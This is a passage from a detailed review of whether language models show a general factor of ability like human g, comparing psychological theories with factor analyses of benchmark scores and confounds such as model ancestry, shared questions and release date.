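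The mutualism model fitted best by a wide margin. Its chi-squared, a measure of misfit, was 0.1, compared with 26.3 for investment theory and 30.1 for g theory, although it had only one more free parameter. Both couplings were positive, at 0.20 from vocabulary to gains in reasoning and 0.14 from reasoning to gains in vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation then repeated the study with 227 children aged 6 to 8, whose abilities should influence each other more because they are developing faster. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), they report couplings of 0.33 and 0.45 from vocabulary to reasoning, and 0.22 and 0.28 in the other direction. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports couplings between 0.13 and 0.28 for children aged 7 to 13, some of whom had a language disorder.

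The pattern is consistent, but it may be partly an artefact. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* reanalyses published data and suggests that the couplings may reflect regression to the mean. If two people get the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, that person is probably the better reasoner and scored below their usual level, because the two abilities correlate. Their reasoning score will tend to be higher next time, even if vocabulary has no effect on reasoning.

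If nobody's abilities changed, the two tests correlated at 0.5, and each had a reliability of 0.9, this effect would still produce a coupling of about 0.15, close to the values for the older group. That group also had little growth to explain, since its average vocabulary score rose only from 58.6 to 59.0. The children's results are harder to dismiss, because their highest coupling was 0.45, and even a reliability of 0.5 would produce only 0.33 in this example.

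Kievit and colleagues also mention a less direct route, in which teenagers with large vocabularies end up in more demanding classes. With language models, researchers can rule out such explanations by choosing what each model is trained on. They can add vocabulary training to only some models, then compare how quickly the two groups learn to reason. They can also reduce measurement error by asking each model thousands of questions.

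### Networks of tests compared with factors

Other researchers have compared the accounts by fitting a network, which has no hidden factor, to scores from a single round of testing. Each test is a point in the network, and the strength of the line between two tests is their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after controlling for all the other tests. Kan, van der Maas and Levine reported in 2019 that networks fitted intelligence data better than a model with g at the top, and argued that this favoured mutualism.

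*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) found the same with 1,112 Hungarians who took the 15 subtests of a standard intelligence test. The g model had a chi-squared of 376 with 85 degrees of freedom, and the network had a chi-squared of 49 with 33. A correct model should have a chi-squared close to its degrees of freedom, so the network appears to fit far better. But the researchers specified the g model in advance, whereas they chose the network's lines using the same scores they then tested it on. Schmank and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the figures directly.

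A well-fitting network would not show that abilities influence one another, either. In the earlier example of five tests that all correlate at 0.64, every partial correlation would be 0.22 even if a single cause produced the scores. Kan's team took their network as support for mutualism, while Schmank and colleagues, including Kovacs and Conway, later took theirs as support for process overlap theory.

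Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, used simulations to test how much such comparisons can reveal. They generated 1,000 datasets from a network and 1,000 from each of two factor models, one in which g affected the tests only through narrower abilities and one in which it affected them directly. The fit statistics identified the true model about 95% of the time. When the network was the true model, the factor models ranked in the same order as they usually do with real test scores, and their fit was similarly imperfect. That is some evidence for a network, but the simulations covered only cases where the true model was one of the three candidates. Kan and colleagues accept that statistical analysis alone can never uncover the true mechanism, because someone can always devise another model that fits equally well.

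Anyone with a complete table of benchmark scores for a large set of language models can run this comparison on them. Ilić and Gignac's set of 591 models is large enough. The results would be as ambiguous as they are for people.

### Whether executive processes contribute separately to g

According to process overlap theory, several distinct executive processes create the correlations between tests, so each should explain a part of g that the others do not. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, tested this prediction on 228 adults aged 18 to 30. To measure selective attention, they asked people to respond to an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. To measure sustained attention, they had people watch a stream of letters for an italic X. In a third task, they measured how quickly people made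 simple choices.

Performance on all three tasks correlated with g, but the tasks all explained the same part of it. A single property behind them, such as mental speed, could produce this result. In Conway and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, each kind of executive process made its own contribution. Troche and colleagues point out that other executive processes might still behave as the theory predicts. Their three measures were also all based on reaction times, which could have made the tasks look more alike than the processes behind them are.

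To run an equivalent test on language models, researchers would need separate measures of abilities such as following instructions, finding information in long documents and keeping to a goal. They could then check whether each ability explains a different part of the general factor.

### A network that grows one fact at a time

*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) describes intelligence in much finer detail, modelling each person's mind as a network of individual facts and procedures that the person either has or has not mastered. Two items can be connected only if the person has mastered both or neither. For example, a child who memorises the answer to one sum adds a mastered item with no connections, but a child who learns a method for addition connects all the sums that the method solves. A systematic mistake connects a group of sums that the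 child gets wrong.

Connected items are always in the same state, so success on one makes success on the others more likely. The model's mathematics therefore guarantees positive correlations between tests, even though the model includes no general ability. The method of addition is rather like one of Thomson's processes, except that the child has to learn it.

The model shows that g could arise in this way, but it is not yet evidence that g does. Savi and colleagues admit that their equations describe a finished network, not its growth, and that nobody has specified exactly what the items and connections are. The model also implies that gaps between people widen as they learn, but the evidence for this is mixed. Language models may suit the theory better than people do, because researchers can treat each benchmark question as an item and see which questions a language model learns to answer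 at the same time.

### Weaker correlations among more able people

Spearman noticed that test scores correlated less strongly among typical children than among children with special educational needs. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study in which researchers divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. The first principal component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers.

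Bardach and colleagues looked for the same effect without splitting their sample. They estimated whether the influence of g on each score weakened as g increased. It did in 26 of 34 estimates, though usually only slightly. The two estimates that clearly showed it strengthening came from the start of kindergarten. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) found stronger correlations among less able children at ages 7, 9 and 10 in a large sample of British twins, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

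Process overlap theory offers the most natural explanation of why less able people's scores vary less from test to test. In this theory, weak executive processes act as a bottleneck that lowers all of a person's scores, whereas the scores of people with strong executive processes depend more on their particular talents.

The basic versions of the other accounts don't predict the effect. Each treats a score as a weighted sum of underlying quantities, and if those quantities follow a bell curve, there is no reason to expect weaker correlations among more able people. Supporters of a single cause can add an assumption, as *How Specific Abilities Might Throw 'g' a Curve* does by comparing g to a fuel whose shortage limits every other ability. Van der Maas and colleagues say that mutualism can explain changes in how closely abilities are related, but it would also need an added assumption to predict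 this effect, such as weaker links between abilities in more able people.

The effect may also have nothing to do with how the mind works. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed in a simulation that it can appear when illness, low motivation or confusion about the language affects some people more than others. Illness, for example, lowers a person's scores on every test and so makes the scores correlate. Similarly, a language model that misunderstands the required answer format will fail on many benchmarks at once. Researchers can compare weak and strong models as they do people, provided they correct such faults and leave out benchmarks that the strong models have nearly mastered.

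### What remains unsettled

Psychologists still disagree about some basic facts, including whether g strengthens during childhood and whether it weakens at high ability. The most direct test of a cause would be to improve one ability and see whether the others improve too. Van der Maas and colleagues note that such transfer is often weak in children and limited to related abilities. This counts against the idea that any kind of learning raises a single general ability, but weak transfer is consistent with both the single-cause account and mutualism.

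More than one of the accounts may be right. Kievit and colleagues think it most likely that children differ in general ability from an early age and that mutualism then amplifies the differences. If so, none of these studies can measure how much each mechanism contributes.

Researchers therefore have no established explanation of g in people that they could apply to the general factor in language models. Even if they had one, it might not apply, because language models learn so differently from children.

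## What factor analyses of model scores have found

Since 2023, more than a dozen studies have applied factor analysis or a related method to language models' benchmark scores. They find that scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, but they differ on how many factors are needed to describe this, from one to eight. Most of these differences have ordinary causes, such as which models and tests the researchers chose and how they decided which factors to keep.

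### The first two studies

The earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The tasks included answering questions about a passage, summarising news articles and solving school arithmetic problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using the Hull method, which weighs how well a factor model fits against how complicated it is, the study identified three factors. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (here, predicting the next piece of ordinary text) for 31%, and reasoning for 17%.

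The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22 with each other. These correlations are compatible with a general factor above the three. By the same product rule that applies to tests, such a factor would have a loading of about 0.5 on reasoning, 0.4 on language modelling and almost exactly 1 on comprehension, so it would be practically the same as comprehension. With only 29 models, these loadings are a rough guide at best, since the 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

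The factor model also fitted poorly. Its CFI, a common measure of fit that approaches 1 when a model reproduces the observed correlations, was 0.70, while researchers usually want at least 0.95. Its RMSEA, another measure of fit, was 0.26 and should be below about 0.08. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample, and found nearly the same three factors with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples.

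A few unusual models also had a large effect on the results, which no method could have fixed. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.1. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the published reasoning scores. One small InstructGPT model scored four standard deviations below average on language modelling and accounts for more than half of the variance in those scores. Replacing these three models with others might have produced different factors.

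Ilić and Gignac tested a specific hypothesis on twenty times as many models. They assigned three of their 12 tests to each of four abilities from human intelligence research: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Most of the tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. They expected four factors with a general factor above them, but the statistical model did not produce a usable solution. For two of the four factors, it estimated that the variance left unexplained by the general factor was negative, which is impossible.

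The correlations help to explain why, because they did not fit well with categories that work for people. HellaSwag, which the researchers had classed as fluid reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test in which the model chooses which of two words completes a sentence. It correlated at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics questions that they had also classed as fluid reasoning. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam.

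Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model fitted acceptably. Ilić and Gignac chose a model with a general factor and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. This model fitted well on most measures, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.98. Because they chose it after seeing the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

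They also left open what the general factor measures. They follow a definition of intelligence as the capacity to complete tasks that are new to the system. A language model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions, so a high score could reflect achievement, as it does when a student has studied past papers. Factor analysis can't settle this, because a model trained on questions like those in every test would score highly on all of them, and so would a model that could work out the answers without such training.

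In their data, larger models do tend to have higher general scores. Among 577 models, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so a straight-line prediction from size leaves about 70% of the variance in that factor unexplained. The correlation was 0.62 when they used ranks to limit the influence of a few very large models. General scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and improved slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Scores on the knowledge and reading factor correlated with size at only 0.11, or 0.42 by ranks, and stopped improving at around 15 billion parameters.

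### One dominant factor and what it leaves over

Later studies of public leaderboards, which rank models by their benchmark scores, similarly found a dominant factor but a poor fit. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed two leaderboards from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first covered 3,792 models and six benchmarks. Every benchmark loaded substantially on a single factor, with loadings from 0.65 for TruthfulQA to almost 1 for a test of school science. However, the RMSEA was 0.30, an even worse fit than in the study of 29 models.

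The single factor did not fully explain the correlations between some benchmarks. After removing its influence, Federiakin found that MMLU and GSM8K still correlated at 0.40, probably because both contain mathematics. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and Federiakin suggests that a model with a strong grasp of common sense may be more likely to repeat those misconceptions. Allowing for these two correlations improved the RMSEA to 0.21, which still indicates a poor fit.

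The second leaderboard had 1,543 models and six harder benchmarks. With scores corrected for guessing, one factor came close to an acceptable fit, and allowing for four leftover correlations brought the RMSEA down to 0.05. Without the correction, Federiakin's procedure selected a largely different set of leftover correlations. He offers an explanation for each one, but some of the correlations may be noise.

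Two of the 2026 studies used more capable models, with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the loadings on the single factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. *One Capability or Many?* reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, across 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with complete scores. The two studies share a data source and several benchmarks, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

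*One Capability or Many?* also ran a test that most such studies lack, hiding the scores on one benchmark at a time and trying to predict them from the other eleven. The main targets were four benchmarks designed to resemble paid professional work. On these, three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one did, lowering the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three factors also did better on the other eight benchmarks. The advantage is small, and it reversed when the predictions came from decision trees instead of linear formulas. Still, parallel analysis had kept only one factor from these data, and the others seem to have contained some real information.

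### The choice of tests

The general factor's share of the variance can differ considerably from one set of tests to another. In Federiakin's two leaderboards, it is 77% for the first and 54% for the second, calculated as the average of the squared loadings. The second figure is only a little above the usual range for human intelligence tests. The leaderboards also covered different models, so the benchmarks may not account for the whole drop. Still, anyone quoting a single percentage for "language models" should say which tests it came from.

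Adding a new kind of test can also add a factor. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 published *BenchMIRT*, a method for finding out what individual benchmark questions measure. Ai2 applied it to answers from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Six test general reasoning and ten test safety, for example by checking whether a model refuses to help with a crime. The method had no information about which benchmarks belonged together, but it found two main dimensions, reasoning and safety, and found them again when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

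The safety dimension is weak evidence against a single general ability. A model that refuses to write a phishing email is usually able to write one, so a safety score reflects what developers trained the model to be willing to do. One of the safety benchmarks, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer system, and counts ignorance or refusal as success. Ai2 found that models that reasoned better scored lower on it. Counting correct answers instead would presumably have made the relationship positive, so whether a benchmark correlates positively with the others can depend on how it is scored.

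A battery can also be too narrow to reveal more than one factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The share was still 76.8% after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, and they took this to mean that the factor was not just reasoning. That may be right, but controlling for one imperfect measure of reasoning would not remove all the influence of a general ability, and what remained would still make the six scores correlate.

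Tests borrowed from psychology give less uniform results. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as repeating a list of digits backwards or naming a colour label while ignoring a conflicting word. The scores had two dimensions, the first closely related to model size. Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into five groups by the human ability each was meant to measure, including working memory and social reasoning. A model's score on a task was not reliably easier to predict from the other tasks in the same group than from a random group of tasks. This fits with the failure of Ilić and Gignac's four human abilities, and suggests that even where models have several separable abilities, these may not be the ones psychologists have identified in people.

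Most of these batteries consist of text, which also limits their range. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave ten recent models a picture-based reasoning test that involves working out the missing part of a pattern. Their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result shows little beyond the need for larger studies with images.

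### Benchmark totals and single questions

Total scores on benchmarks can correlate much more strongly than answers to individual questions. Suppose each benchmark has 100 questions, and two questions correlate at 0.10 if they come from the same benchmark and at 0.08 if they come from different ones. These correlations are low because one right or wrong answer is a poor guide to a model's ability. If each question's score is standardised to a variance of 1, the variance of a benchmark's total is 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.10 = 1,090, and the covariance between two totals is 100 × 100 × 0.08 = 800. The totals therefore correlate at 800/1,090, or 0.73, the same as the average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data.

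For the same models, the first component would account for 76% of the variance in the 12 totals but 8% of the variance in scores on the 1,200 individual questions. The share is higher for the totals because, as with subtests, adding up questions cancels most of what is peculiar to each one.

In this example, eleven smaller dimensions distinguish the benchmarks from one another, and their eigenvalues also depend on whether the analysis uses totals or questions. Each has an eigenvalue of 0.27 among the totals, which is far too low to keep it under any of the usual rules. The eigenvalue rises to 2.9 among the questions, where an analysis of enough models could detect these dimensions.

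This may partly explain why question-level studies tend to report more dimensions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used 858 questions from the same six benchmarks as Federiakin's first leaderboard. It describes three factors: quantitative reasoning (in which GSM8K questions were prominent), practical common sense (HellaSwag) and resistance to misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Those three benchmarks were also involved in the leftover correlations that kept Federiakin's single factor from fitting well. The two analyses seem to have found similar patterns, which the 2026 study treats as abilities and Federiakin's treats as exceptions to a general factor. However, the 2026 researchers chose three factors because the results were stable and easy to interpret, so their study is not evidence that three is the correct number.

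Even one benchmark can have several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. It found several eigenvalues larger than those from random data with the same proportion of passes on each question. The study concludes that one dimension is not enough, but that the analysis can't identify what the others represent. One of them may involve copyright, since Ai2 found that HarmBench's questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than the rest.

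### Rules for keeping factors

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest count, with eight factors from 60 models tested on 44 tasks. The factors include general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 (Kaiser's rule) and aimed to explain 85% of the variance.

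Kaiser's rule is lenient when there are many tests and few models. The eigenvalues of a correlation table average 1, so some exceed 1 even if the data are random. For random scores from 60 models on 44 tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 and the largest would be a little over 3. Parallel analysis might have eliminated some of the eight factors. The sixth, labelled social and ethical judgement, has a highest loading of 0.38, so it accounts for only 14% of the variance even in the task most closely related to it.

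However, when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models and repeated the analysis, all eight factors reappeared in almost the same form. Factors produced by random noise would not usually be this stable. Stability doesn't show that each factor is a separate ability, though, because a quirk that several tasks share, such as the way they are scored, would also produce a stable factor.

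Parallel analysis has the opposite bias when scores correlate very strongly, and tends to keep too few factors. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. The second eigenvalue can reach about 1.5 in random data of that size. Parallel analysis would therefore keep a second factor only if it accounted for about 60% of the remaining variance, so it would probably miss a real but modest second ability.

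The table shows the rule behind each count in studies that analysed scores on whole tasks or benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the number of factors was set | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3, correlated |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then changes to improve fit | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Federiakin, first leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 | One assumed, then leftover correlations added | 1 |
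| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% target | 8, uncorrelated |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, which it describes as consistent with one general ability. But it used three dimensions to predict scores, because three eigenvalues exceeded the threshold from random data. Both choices are defensible, since one factor can explain most of the variance while smaller factors are still useful for prediction.

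### Rotation

Researchers can also describe the same factors in different ways. In a hypothetical battery, every test has a loading of 0.8 on a first factor. On a second factor, the language tests have loadings of 0.4 and the mathematics tests −0.4. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and two tests of different kinds at 0.8² − 0.4² = 0.48. The first factor accounts for 64% of the variance and looks very much like g.

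An analyst can rotate the factors without changing the correlations they predict. After a 45-degree rotation, each language test has a loading of 0.85 on one factor and 0.28 on the other, and each mathematics test has the reverse. The predicted correlations are still 0.80 and 0.48, but there are now two equal abilities, each accounting for 40% of the variance, and no general factor.

A third option is to let the factors correlate. Each test can then load 0.89 on its own factor and zero on the other, with a correlation of 0.6 between the factors. All three descriptions fit the data equally well.

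Burnell and colleagues used three correlated factors, and Maimon and colleagues used eight uncorrelated ones. Neither study could have reported a dominant general factor in its main results, because both methods spread the shared variance over several factors. Their results therefore conflict less with Ilić and Gignac's single factor than the difference in number suggests. A general factor could still appear, for example, in the correlations between Burnell's factors. In Maimon's analysis, much of it may be in the first factor, which covers many everyday language tasks.

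### The range of models

A sample that mixes very weak and very strong models will produce high correlations between tests almost regardless of how abilities are organised. For example, two tests might be uncorrelated among weak models and also among strong ones. If half the sample is weak and half is strong, and the strong models average two within-group standard deviations higher on both tests, the scores correlate at 0.5 across the whole sample. If the gap is 3.3 standard deviations, the correlation is 0.73.

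Something like this may have happened in Ilić and Gignac's data. Their models ranged from about 100 million to more than 80 billion parameters. On five of the tests, covering history, ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, the scores had a kurtosis between −1.5 and −1.6. Kurtosis is a measure of a distribution's shape that is 0 for a bell curve, −1.2 for scores spread evenly over a range, and −2 for scores split equally between two values. This suggests that the models formed two clusters, perhaps one scoring near chance and another answering many questions correctly. The same five tests had the highest correlations with one another, from 0.94 to 0.99.

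Samples of people seldom vary this much. The closest equivalent would be giving five-year-olds and adults the same exam and ignoring their ages. Spearman adjusted his schoolboys' ranks for age to avoid a milder version of this problem. A wide range is reasonable if the aim is to describe all existing models, but the general factor may then mostly separate models that work from models that barely do, and show much less about how good models differ from each other.

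### Why a larger share than in people is weak evidence for a single cause

The general factor accounts for 66% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's data, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. Krakauer found a first component that accounts for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Changing one number in any of the three accounts can produce a larger share, so a larger share is not enough to conclude that language models have a single general ability to a greater degree than people do. The table shows the value each account needs to match the average correlation in people and in Ilić and Gignac's models. For mutualism, it assumes five equally linked abilities.

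| Account | Number that changes | People (r = 0.47) | Language models (r = 0.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Loading of each test | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Sampling | Share of processes each test uses | 47% | 73% |
| Mutualism | Strength of each link | 0.129 | 0.173 |

Sampling theory could explain this if language models reuse more of the same processes across tasks than people do, and mutualism could explain it if the models' abilities help each other slightly more than people's do. Both are plausible, and the correlations alone give no reason to prefer a stronger common cause over either of these explanations.

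Part of the difference also comes from measurement. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97, because models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired or distracted. They put the reliability of human intelligence tests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. With a reliability of 0.78, Spearman's correction raises the human correlation from 0.47 to 0.60. It raises the model correlation only from 0.73 to 0.75, so the gap shrinks from 0.26 to 0.15. In line with this, the average correlation among their six shortest tests was 0.63.

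The narrow range of tests probably explains some of the rest of the difference. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac note that the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 with one another, well above the average for human tests in general. They believe a real difference remains, and they may be right, but their comparison doesn't adjust for the much wider range of ability among models, which could explain all of it.

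The poor fit of the one-factor models is more informative than the size of the factor. The simplest single-cause account predicts no connection between any two tests once the common cause is removed, but Ilić and Gignac, and separately Federiakin, had to add connections between particular tests. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50), which a single ability could not explain because it would have to rise and fall at the same time. The simplest account is therefore probably wrong for language models, as it is for people. A version with one broad cause and several narrower ones would fit these results, but so would versions of the other two accounts.

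## Shared ancestry, release dates and developers' choices as sources of correlation

Benchmark scores could correlate even if language models had no general ability. Many models are modified copies of others, developers train them on much of the same text, and benchmarks contain questions taken from one another. Newer models also tend to score higher than older ones across benchmarks. Only some of these facts can explain why nearly all the correlations are positive.

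### Copies and relatives

Factor analysis treats each model as a separate test-taker, but many models are closely related. A developer releases a base model, and other people fine-tune it (train it a little further) and publish the results under new names. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a dataset of 285 models from Hugging Face's two leaderboards, which belong to 170 families. The 168 models from the first leaderboard belong to 75 families.

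Near-copies of models make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose twelve benchmarks measured twelve unrelated abilities, and a table of 500 models consisted of close copies of ten originals. The correlations between benchmarks would typically differ from zero by about 0.33, as they would for ten independent models, instead of by 0.04, as they would for 500. The largest eigenvalue would be around 3.5. Parallel analysis would compare it with the largest eigenvalue in random data for 500 independent models, about 1.3, and would keep several factors produced by chance.

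These accidental correlations, however, would be negative about as often as positive. Copying can make a result look too certain and create minor factors, but it can't by itself make every correlation in a large table positive. When *One Capability or Many?* kept only one row per base model, reducing 96 configurations to 89 models, the first factor's share of the variance explained by three factors rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. A statistic that moves by 16 points when seven rows are removed is not very reliable, but if copies had inflated the first factor's share, removing them would have lowered it.

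A good precaution is to resample whole families of models when calculating margins of error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 models from 31 families. Resampling by family requires knowing which models are related, which developers don't always disclose. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers family trees from models' outputs, much as biologists infer them from genes. It treats each prompt as a gene and the start of a model's continuation as that model's variant of the gene, and it recovered known families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses another measure of similarity between models' outputs, and finds that more similar models tend to fail together. The two methods rank pairs of models differently, so shared ancestry may not be the only kind of similarity that matters.

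### Shared text and shared questions

Correlations between scores depend on differences between models, and training text that is the same for every model can't make them differ. Overlap between models' collections of internet text therefore can't produce the correlations on its own, though Krakauer suggests it may be their cause.

The amount of training text can make scores in different fields correlate. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) describes training sets growing from 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for Meta's LLaMA to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and roughly 15 trillion for later models. A larger sample of the internet contains more text about law, medicine and programming. A model trained on it could improve in all three fields even if the abilities had no effect on one another.

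Benchmarks also overlap. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 42.6% reused data from existing ones. If two 100-question benchmarks share 40 questions, and success on each question is unrelated to success on any other, the total scores still correlate at 0.40. The arithmetic is the same as for Thomson's bonds, with questions in place of mental processes. But benchmarks that share no questions, such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, also correlate.

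Bean and colleagues point out that reusing questions also increases the risk of contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. Contamination of a single benchmark would tend to lower its correlation with the others, because it affects only that benchmark's scores. It raises correlations only when questions from many benchmarks leak into the same models' training data. This could easily happen, since a developer who is careless about one benchmark is probably careless about the rest.

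### Question format and benchmark family

In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks using perplexity as well as scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and a low value suggests that the model's training data contained plenty of similar text. For each of 89 benchmarks, they searched billions of tokens of ordinary writing and code for the tokens whose perplexity best predicted the scores of 32 models. These tokens, each with the text leading up to it, formed the benchmark's signature. Two signatures overlap if the models that predict one relatively well also predict the other relatively well.

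Scores on almost all pairs of benchmarks correlated highly, and the correlations were highest between tests from the same collection or with the same question format. MMLU's history scores correlated more strongly with its chemistry scores than with scores on a history test from outside MMLU. The signatures did not show this bias. Their average correlation was 0.285 between benchmarks designed to test the same kind of ability and 0.105 between benchmarks designed to test different kinds. Coding overlapped least with the other abilities, while mathematics and logic overlapped at 0.21.

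Weak models predict nearly all text badly, so Wu and colleagues first expressed each model's perplexities relative to that model's own average. This step removes most of the differences in overall level between models. A general factor consists of those differences, so these low figures are not evidence against a general ability. Searching billions of tokens with only 32 models also risks chance matches, although Wu and colleagues report that the method also worked on models they had left out.

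Desai and colleagues found a similar effect of format. They used a regression to predict how strongly each pair of tests would correlate, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format (multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, or free answers graded by another language model) and 0.138 for sharing a subject. The tests graded by a language model largely formed their own group. Some of these were refusal tests, which also differ from the others in substance, so the effects of format and substance are hard to separate completely.

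They also found that reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with one another. Giving each model one ability for both kinds of test predicted individual answers about as well as giving it two. A general ability would produce this pattern, but so would any of the other influences that raise all scores together.

A model that reliably answers with a single letter when asked to has a real, if minor, ability that helps it on every multiple-choice exam, so a shared format is not necessarily a flaw in the tests. Under process overlap theory, this ability would be one of the shared processes. Whether or not it is a flaw, a shared format mainly explains why some correlations are higher than others, and tests with different formats usually correlate too.

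### Later models are better at everything

Release date is a more serious alternative explanation to general ability because it can make every correlation positive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

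If release date accounts for a share dⱼ of the variance in test j and a share dₖ in test k, and nothing else connects the two tests, their correlation is

rⱼₖ = √(dⱼdₖ)

The single-cause formula can be applied with release date as the cause. In Krakauer's data, the share of variance explained by a straight-line trend over time ranges from 47% for GSM8K to 72% for GPQA Diamond. The trend alone would therefore make these two tests correlate at 0.58.

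Krakauer's 39 models date from February 2019 to December 2025, and he took most of their scores from developers' reports. His first component, which accounted for 90% of the variance, comes from the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. He then fitted a trend line to the scores on each test and kept only the gap between each model's score and the line. All ten correlations between these gaps were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the gaps' variance.

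The drop from 90% to 77% makes the influence of time look smaller than it is, because the second analysis rescales each test's detrended scores to a variance of 1. Suppose the trend accounts for 60% of the variance in every test, about the middle of Krakauer's range. The first component after detrending then captures 77% of the remaining 40%, or 31% of the original variance. Adding the trend's 60% gives 91%, almost exactly the original component's 90%. So roughly two-thirds of Krakauer's general factor follows release date, and a third reflects differences between models that the trend doesn't explain.

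*One Capability or Many?* reports a similar result for newer models, with release date accounting for about half of the variance in scores on the first factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is much less certain, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. When the analysis used one row per base model, the fall was 24 points.

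*One Capability or Many?* points out that the trend in scores over time contains real progress, because later models have better data, algorithms and training. If those improvements raised a single general ability, adjusting for release date would remove much of what researchers hoped to measure. If developers instead improved each ability separately every year, the trend would be misleading and the adjustment would be right. Both cases produce the same scores, so the scores alone can't show whether to adjust.

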